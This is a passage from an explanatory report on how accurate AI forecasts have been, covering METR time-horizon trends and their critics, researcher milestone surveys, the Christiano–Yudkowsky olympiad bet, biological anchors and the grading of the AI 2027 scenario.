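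Critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This is a fair objection to the exact ratios, because the long horizons in the comparison come from a conversion rather than from METR's measurements. But it does not explain why agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, and criticises it for this. But even a six-month lead would multiply time horizons by only about three at the fast rate, far less than 33.

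A more serious objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work, or to use a file that no longer exists. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, and Naam's measure would stay at or near zero however good agents became. A 50% threshold is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If a tenth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, excluding them would raise the success rate from 46% to 51%. Naam's choice of 80% may therefore make the gap look larger and more persistent than it is.

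The two sets of hours may also be for different kinds of people. METR's times come from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, this difference could explain much of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of two to seven for messier tasks and other causes.

Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. METR found weaker results on tasks that require judgement, and Kwa mentions in METR's note that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, so success rates should fall as prices rise, and Kwa does not know why they didn't.

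### Is METR's graph worth anything?

Naam objects mainly to how people use METR's graph. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. Some of the criticisms repeat limits that METR had already disclosed, such as its use of artificial tasks. In METR's first paper, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take a person at least a minute. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

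Witkin also believes that models have seen many of the tasks before. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR's first suite took from its HCAST collection. Of these, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. A model trained on the web might have memorised some answers.

The harshest criticism is of METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. Witkin thinks this makes the times unrepresentative and too long.

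METR did not comment before Witkin's essay appeared, but it had already addressed the most important point in earlier publications. It argued that an error affecting every human completion time equally would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks, because an expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than anyone else but might finish a ten-hour task in two hours. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower than METR estimates.

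Kwa responds that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. For example, suppose the longest tasks really take a tenth of the time METR assigned to them, and the error shrinks steadily to zero for the shortest tasks. The range would then be a factor of 1,000, and every doubling time would be a third longer, so 3.6 months would become 4.8. That would noticeably delay reaching a work-year threshold, but growth would still be exponential and fast.

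Witkin is right that METR's published confidence intervals do not include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler's later check included it and found nearly the same doubling time. But the recent trend depends heavily on long tasks, whose human times are poorly measured, so Witkin's argument is stronger against the claim that progress sped up than against the trend since 2019.

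A reader commented on Transformer, which published the essay, that the graph must contain some information, and asked Witkin for concrete predictions. Witkin replied that people should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is improving at software engineering, which nobody doubts. Witkin also responded to the argument that other fields show similar trends, saying that the benchmarks in those fields have the same faults as METR's and that AI companies train for all of them.

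*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite took between one and four hours, most of them hacking challenges and machine-learning problems. A company could raise its models' time horizon considerably by training on similar problems, and OpenAI has openly worked on both skills.

This makes the graph a poor guide to AI's general ability. It weakens the graph less as a warning sign, because hacking and AI research are two of the abilities that people fear. A model deliberately trained to hack can still hack, though the skill may not extend beyond the practice problems.

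### Abilities that are still near zero

Naam and Witkin think the trend makes AI look more capable than it is. Erdil worries instead that extrapolation underestimates future AI because it leaves out abilities that are barely noticeable today.

Erdil takes his examples from economists. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could spell out what to do in every contingency, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He based this on tasks that language models could already help with, so the estimate left out whatever AI might learn to do in that time. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but not for what a decade of progress will bring.

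An S-curve shows why such abilities are easy to miss. Suppose a model's ability rises by 1.5 units a year on the logistic scale used for benchmarks, from a first score of 0.1%. A year later the score is 0.45%. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in about 140 years. But if ability keeps rising at the same rate, the score is 2% after two years, 8% after three, 29% after four and 64% after five.

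In practice, the early warning would be even weaker. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would usually get every question wrong, and so would many models at 0.45%. Researchers would see repeated scores of zero and could not tell whether the ability was five years away or fifty.

Plotting the scores on the right scale solves only part of the problem. Someone could have used a logistic curve to predict this rise only if they already had small non-zero scores and knew that ability would keep improving at the same rate. New methods can change that rate. Erdil points to the jump in language models' mathematical performance when developers let them use more computing power for each answer.

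A time horizon has the advantage of giving even a weak model a measurable score, because the model can succeed on easier tasks. But it covers only the kinds of task in the suite. If no task requires planning a biological experiment, for instance, the trend provides no direct information about when AI will be able to plan one.

### How a smooth average can hide a sudden change

Even an ability that the suite covers can change suddenly without showing in the overall trend. Suppose an index averages 50 abilities, each of which jumps from 0% to 100% in a single month, and the jumps are spread evenly over five years. The index then rises steadily, by an average of 1.7 points a month. When AI learns to carry out a serious cyberattack, that ability adds two points to the index, which nobody would notice.

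Dangerous abilities may be especially prone to jumps because many of them require a long series of steps to go right. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If an agent cannot recover from mistakes and each step has the same independent chance of success, its chance of completing the attack is that number raised to the power of 32:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
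|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Between the first row and the third, the agent gets 8 points better at each step and about 15 times more likely to complete the attack. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes the change less abrupt, but a measure of success on single steps would still show gradual progress while the agent went from rarely completing the attack to commonly completing it.

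OpenAI's data on types of task show how an average can make a danger look closer or further away than it is. Full automation of AI research requires competence at nearly every part of the job, so the 25% success rate on serving code may delay it even if agents become excellent at monitoring. The average makes that kind of danger look closer than it is. A cyberattack requires a narrower set of skills, and if those are an AI's best skills, the average makes the danger look further away. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence about its hacking ability in particular. Extending a general capability trend would not have given the company a reason to add them that month.

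## How accurate have forecasts of milestones been?

The longest record of AI milestone forecasts comes from surveys of researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. According to Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 people answered, 21% of those Grace contacted. In 2022 Grace repeated the questions word for word, and about 740 people answered, a response rate of 17%. Only 45 of them had taken part in 2016.

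Alexander checked the median dates against events up to June 2023, partly with the help of three judges. The table shows the 16 milestones that AI had reached by then or whose dates, as forecast in 2016, had passed.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
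| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Build a 3D model from a video | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 (disputed) |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 (disputed) |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
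| Give good answers where no answer is definitely correct | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | No |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | No |
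| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | No |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | No |

Six milestones came before the median date forecast in 2016, two came in the predicted year, and eight were late. Of the late ones, three arrived within about a year of the predicted date and five had not yet arrived. Alexander counts only six late milestones in his text, but the dates in his table give eight. On either count, the 2016 researchers had no strong bias in one direction. Angry Birds was the only milestone AI had missed that they had been 90% sure it would reach by then.

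The dates look less impressive because so many of them bunch together. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians fell in 2026, exactly ten years ahead, including those of all six early milestones. In 2022, 16 fell exactly five years ahead. Many respondents were probably giving round numbers. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and keep giving it as time passes. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number.

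This habit did little harm in 2016 but a lot in 2022. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten top players in 2019. Three months after the survey ended, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the judges ruled had reached five more milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which researchers expected the tasks to be achieved correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

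### The milestones since June 2023

For 28 of the 32 milestones, the median date forecast in 2016 will have passed by the end of 2026. There seems to be no later item-by-item tally, but some of the remaining milestones are easy to judge.

The largest error in the survey concerns mathematics. The median date for AI to prove new theorems as difficult as those in top journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 one. AI did this in 2026, forty years before the first date. The question depends only on the theorem's difficulty, so waiting for referees doesn't make it ambiguous, as it did for Cotra's forecast about journal papers. Researchers in 2016 also expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051. AI can very likely do this already, given its results at the mathematics olympiad, described below.

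Other items are still open to dispute:

- Alexander's two tables disagree about 3D models and speech transcription. AI has reached both in the comparison with the 2016 survey but neither in the comparison with the 2022 one.
- A song has to be "good enough" to reach the US Top 40. It need not enter the chart, so somebody has to judge how good it is.
- An AI-written novel, by contrast, must become a *New York Times* bestseller, which depends on publishers and readers as well as on the writing.
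- One item asks AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, about 50,000. A developer who wants a strong Go program has little reason to accept that limit.
- Translating "as well as a fluent but non-expert human" could be true for French and false for a language with few written texts.

Laundry, Lego and a 5-kilometre race need robots as well as software, so the progress of language models is a poor guide to them.

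### All tasks or all occupations?

Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways. Respondents were asked either when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers or, after a list of particular jobs, when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2016 the median answer was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, though the two should have been close because occupations consist of tasks.

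A difference of 77 years is far larger than most changes between surveys. Alexander's explanation is that few respondents had thought about the question before, so they made up an answer on the spot, and small differences in wording could change it a lot. The two dates also change by different amounts in response to news. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, a year after the previous survey. The date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

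The answers were also inconsistent on narrower questions. In 2016, researchers named 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of mastering a certain image-classification task, but when asked how likely AI was to master it by 2026, they also said 50%.

The same survey answers can produce different forecast dates. Alexander gives 2046 as the median forecast from 2016 for AI writing a bestselling novel. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, gives the 2016 median as 2059, presumably because it pooled the individual answers differently. The 2019 respondents said 2034, which is 12 or 25 years earlier, depending on the 2016 figure used.

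### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 contests would win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

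They bet no money. The stake was "epistemic credit", measured by how much more probability one person had put on the outcome than the other. Taking Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the credit was:

- if an AI won gold, log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky;
- if none did, log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. According to a DeepMind statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A gold medal at that speed would not have met Christiano's conditions, which required the AI to keep to the students' time limits.

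Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had reached 85% by the time traders were discussing OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, but it fell to 45% before the 2025 contest. Another Manifold market with its own rules, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 38%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models solved the first five problems within the students' time limits and without tools or internet access. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved.

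Yudkowsky's 16% was better than Christiano's 8%, but neither was a good forecast. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.71 and 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, problem 6, which neither model solved.

That result held for only one more year. In July 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote) both got full marks, which requires solving all six problems, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). An announcement from 中华网, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes the olympiad's president confirming Huawei's 42 points and calls it the world's first perfect score by an AI agent. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect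 score instead.

### What people had to settle first

Christiano and Yudkowsky had not written full rules for their bet, and Manifold traders spent years arguing about what would count. Some wanted to settle the bet immediately by testing a new model on the 2024 problems. Others objected that a model trained after a contest might have seen the answers. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest could now decide the bet.

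The deadline was also unclear. Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest, but Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later said that letting an AI attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year would have raised his forecast from 8% to about 10%.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published terms for conceding. A company could grade its own proofs if its conclusion looked defensible. It could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best, but it could split its computing power among many approaches if the system itself chose the final answer. Christiano would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made the attempt less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failed attempt.

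After the results, the mathematician Terence Tao also noted that a student team would do much better if its leader could rewrite the questions, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw after a bad day. He therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Tao's concern is a good reason not to rank AI companies by their scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models could solve the problems, since anyone can read the proofs.

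Other questions about the same medal had different outcomes:

- Manifold cancelled a version of the market with real prizes because its criteria were not good enough.
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as No within days of the announcements. A trader objected that Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had reached gold level with public models. The market's creator replied that they had given the model hints, and that people who know the solutions can nudge a model towards them.
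- On the real-money site Polymarket, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on whether any AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows the last trades pricing No at 99.9 cents on the dollar, months after the two golds. The rules named two AI competitions as the source, and presumably neither had declared a winner.
- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after the 2025 results, with an estimate of August 2026, because neither winning model was open-source.

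*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet that was better prepared. The two bettors used Metaculus' criteria without the open-source condition and named an adjudicator. The criteria accept only the most recent olympiad, which would have prevented the argument over the 2024 problems.

The medal was also a rough measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that public models could already solve some medium-difficulty problems and that the new models failed on the hardest one, which left little room to demonstrate progress. Christiano had expected that a more traditional theorem-proving program could win gold in the 10–20% of years when the problems happened to suit machines. Whether the question resolved in 2024, 2025 or 2026 therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

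### The State of AI Report's predictions

The venture capital firm Air Street Capital ends its annual State of AI Report (2026) with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following year's report. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, the firm counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The same people choose, word and grade the predictions. They publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording, so outsiders can challenge a grade. However, partial hits leave the graders a lot of discretion. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they count as hits. For the 2025 predictions, which had two hits and five partial hits, the rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partial hits are counted.

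The predictions also come without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events that most people thought had a 10% chance, but poor for events they considered nearly certain. The report says most of its predictions are of unlikely events, but it gives no independent estimate of how unlikely they were.

Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus crowd forecasts with a baseline, Laplace's rule of succession, on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat the baseline by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. Its advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions, perhaps because they were harder.

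### Which milestones get into the record

A tally made soon after a survey will find mostly early arrivals. Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 survey predicted and none that came on time or late. None could have been late, because the tally stopped in June 2023 and the survey's earliest median was 2024, for Angry Birds. Better evidence of error is that the surveyed researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

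Even unbiased forecasters can look too cautious if they are scored early. Suppose they predict that ten milestones will each take ten years, and five arrive in year five and five in year fifteen. Anyone who scores the forecasts after eight years will see five early arrivals and five open questions.

The forecasting record can omit long-range disagreements entirely. Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that both would take a risk. They found no clear disagreement that would resolve before AI had transformed the world. That left the olympiad, which Yudkowsky had picked as the prediction he disagreed with most. Christiano later called this choice adverse selection and admitted that he had overestimated how hard tasks were in a field he knew well.

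People tend to write questions about what is already in the news. These milestones tend to resolve sooner than ones drawn at random from the things people can do, because they attract more effort. Christiano published the bet in response to an OpenAI announcement about formal mathematics, and noted then that investment in theorem proving had been low. Within four years several leading companies were competing for the medal. Angry Birds attracted no comparable effort and was still unbeaten in 2023.

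A single event can also settle many questions. The 2025 golds affected at least six of the bets and markets described here, so counting each as a separate success or failure would exaggerate how much we know about forecasters.

### Were forecasts too early or too late?

For tasks that involve language and mathematics, forecasters mostly expected AI to take longer than it did. The crowd forecasts of olympiad gold quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* show how this error changed:

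| Forecast made in July | Median date | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

The crowd overestimated the wait more than fivefold in 2021 and by a factor of two to two and a half in each later year. The gold medal at the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, also came early. Metaculus forecasters answering *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) expected it in November 2025, but the question resolved in February 2025.

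Researchers also became less cautious. In Grace's 2023 survey, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same chance that by then it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents that complete eight-hour research projects can very probably do both already. If so, these forecasts were at most a few years too late, compared with 40 years for the 2016 forecast on the theorem question.

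Forecasts for some games and physical tasks were too early. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry and win at Angry Birds by about 2021, but in June 2023 it could do neither as well as the best humans. The State of AI Report's wrong predictions were also mostly too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this happened later, by 2022. The report was least accurate on geopolitics and investment, where it scored 38% with half credit for partly correct predictions, compared with 63% for research. Metaculus' forecast for weakly general AI has also moved later since 2024, partly because nobody has run the tests that the question requires.

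## How accurate have forecasts from trends been?

Forecasters have nearly always been right that AI metrics would rise, but they have been much less reliable about how fast. Their worst errors came when the rate of growth changed. Most forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, including those for milestones in language and mathematics, but some overestimated it.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

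In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high, but AI reached that level in 2022.

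| Date | Crowd's forecast from 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | about 95%, reached by September 2024 |

Nearly all of the first year's error came from one model, Google's Minerva. It raised the record from 7% to 50% in a single step, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). On the S-curve scale for benchmark scores, the crowd expected steady progress of about 0.7 units a year, but the score rose by 2.6 units in the first year and 0.8 in the second. The crowd's rate was about right for an ordinary year but did not allow for a jump like Minerva's.

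The software may have contributed. One participant recalled in a comment on Steinhardt's post that Hypermind limited how wide a curve forecasters could draw, so even forecasters who suspected a jump might have been unable to give it much probability. Only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image-recognition models could withstand deliberately misleading pictures, improved more slowly than the crowd expected.

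In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Hypermind's crowd did worse on MMLU. Its median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the methods of two published models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far above the range the crowd thought likely.

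Besides using a trend line, Steinhardt listed the improvements researchers might make and estimated how many points each would add to the MATH score. Most of them happened, and the total gain was a few points larger than his estimate, partly because he forgot that companies would train bigger models on more text. Two good forecasts are weak evidence that it helps to know what is driving a trend.

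### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 tried to date human-level AI from a trend in computing power. The quantity it followed was effective compute, the number of operations available for training a model, scaled up as better algorithms get more out of each one. GPT-3 had used about 10²³ operations. Cotra estimated how many a human-level AI would need from several comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of the human brain. With a constant growth rate, the rest is simple:

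years = log(operations needed ÷ operations available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The median forecast in Cotra's report was about 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now describes this as some twenty years too late and explains the error with a comparison by John Crox. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data show that it grew 10.7-fold. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the rate Cotra expected and less than one year at the rate Epoch AI found, so a gap of ten such increases would take 18 years to close instead of about 10.

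Cotra's report was roughly right about how much companies would spend on data centres and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Its large error was about algorithms, which Cotra expected to become 30% more efficient each year but which improved by 200% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in the forecast growth rate.

The 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition. It found that the computing power later programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the estimate because researchers can make unusually quick progress on a narrow, well-defined test. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more left to improve. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, though the unadjusted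 rate would still have been far too low. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least attention.

Critics mostly attacked the biological comparisons, but these turned out to have little effect on the forecast. Using only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that last hours to days, hardly changes the predicted date.

Nobody can yet check the forecast dates for human-level AI, because it has not arrived. "Twenty years too late" compares an old forecast with newer ones, which may also be wrong. The most encouraging result in Crox's analysis likewise matches current opinion, not a known outcome. Researcher Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in 2023 with a median of 2043, and when Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, it gave 2030.

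People have measured the growth rates, and the report was both wrong and overconfident about them. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had argued that its range was too narrow because it treated the growth rates as fixed numbers instead of uncertain ones.

### METR's seven-month doubling

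Kwa and colleagues published METR's trend line in March 2025, so the models that came later provide a fair test of it. The line can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025:

predicted horizon = 59 minutes × 2^(days since February 2025 ÷ 212)

| Model | Release | Predicted | METR's estimate | Ahead of the line by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 3 months |
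| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | about 5 hours | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours | 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.7 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 15 months |

For most of 2025, the trend line seemed to underestimate progress only slightly. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* placed four of that year's models, including GPT-5, one to three months ahead of it, but the gap then widened quickly.

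For the end of 2026, the original line gives a horizon of 9 hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. Even the fastest doubling time in the original 95% interval, 171 days, gives only 15 hours, and Mythos Preview exceeded that in the spring. The best models of late 2026 are probably much further ahead. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours and horizons then grew at that rate, the best models had reached about 67 hours by that day, compared with 8 hours on the original line. The 67-hour figure is an extrapolation from an uncertain starting point, since METR could not measure Mythos Preview precisely.

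METR's new tasks account for some of the overshoot. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.55. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by the same factor gives 7.7 hours, still two and a half times the prediction. The lower end of Opus 4.6's wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is also above the prediction.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* supports the same conclusion with a separate series, measuring time horizons on another benchmark and using a language model to estimate how long each task would take a person. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months, which excludes seven. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, compared with METR's 12, so the two sets of horizons are not interchangeable. As with METR's own results, the doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon lengths.

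Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is uneven, with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes lengthening after relatively little gain in ability, but this does not explain the error either. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Models therefore passed through this range during the period Kwa and colleagues used to fit their line, and all four models in the table are beyond it. If anything, ability grew more slowly before 2025 than the seven-month doubling suggests, and the later speed-up was larger than it looks.

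METR's most prominent prediction, which was vaguer and is not yet due, was that in under five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. That now looks likely to happen early.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

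Cotra's forecast started from Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate, the horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because the doubling time might have recently shortened. On the tasks METR was then using, models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, which would give 64 hours by the end of the year. Cotra knew about both rates but chose a forecast close to what the slower one implied.

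Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and this one model accounted for 1.3 of them. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

Cotra based this on specific tasks and projects that AI agents had completed, rather than on the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, though not perfectly. Such projects would take a person weeks or months.

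Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours would have to double about every three and a half months to reach 100 hours by the end of December. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, gives 96 hours, so the revised forecast looks about right and the original one much too low. Neither forecast is easy to check, and Cotra expected METR to have trouble building tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks. A model could have a 50% success rate on 100-hour tasks and still fall short of that standard.

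Cotra also doubts that the number will keep its meaning. People can't usefully share a single bug fix, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well, and they can nearly always divide one that takes years. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can do 80 hours of work might be able to handle a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because even well-organised teams depend on people who understand the whole project. But if it works at all well, forecasts of 100 hours and 1,000 hours would describe nearly the same ability. A METR colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

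### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, makes enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo express the result as a "pace", which is how fast a quantity is rising relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and took six months to reach $500 billion, a pace of about a third.

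In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, preliminary results suggested 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. Dividing an event's waiting time in the scenario by the pace gives its projected waiting time, so an event 20 months into the scenario would arrive after about 31 months at 65% and 27 months at 75%.

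The average hides errors in both directions:

- **Coding scores** were too high. The scenario had the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue** was slightly too low. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Time horizons** were on schedule or a third too slow, depending on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the authors say they intended, and at 0.66 times the pace of the one they mistakenly put in their graph.

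There is no natural way to combine such different things into one pace. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reasons for preferring the lower figures, but the choice of method changes the result as much as the following six months of AI progress did.

Part of the later rise may also come from a change in which predictions they graded. The August assessment dropped older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses. The measured pace can also fall when progress has not slowed. In the same assessment, AI's contribution to research scored poorly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was when the scenario began, which made progress look slow.

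A pace measured in the first year is also weak evidence about the most important part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development during 2027. If that feedback is weaker or stronger than forecast, dividing by 0.75 will give the wrong date.

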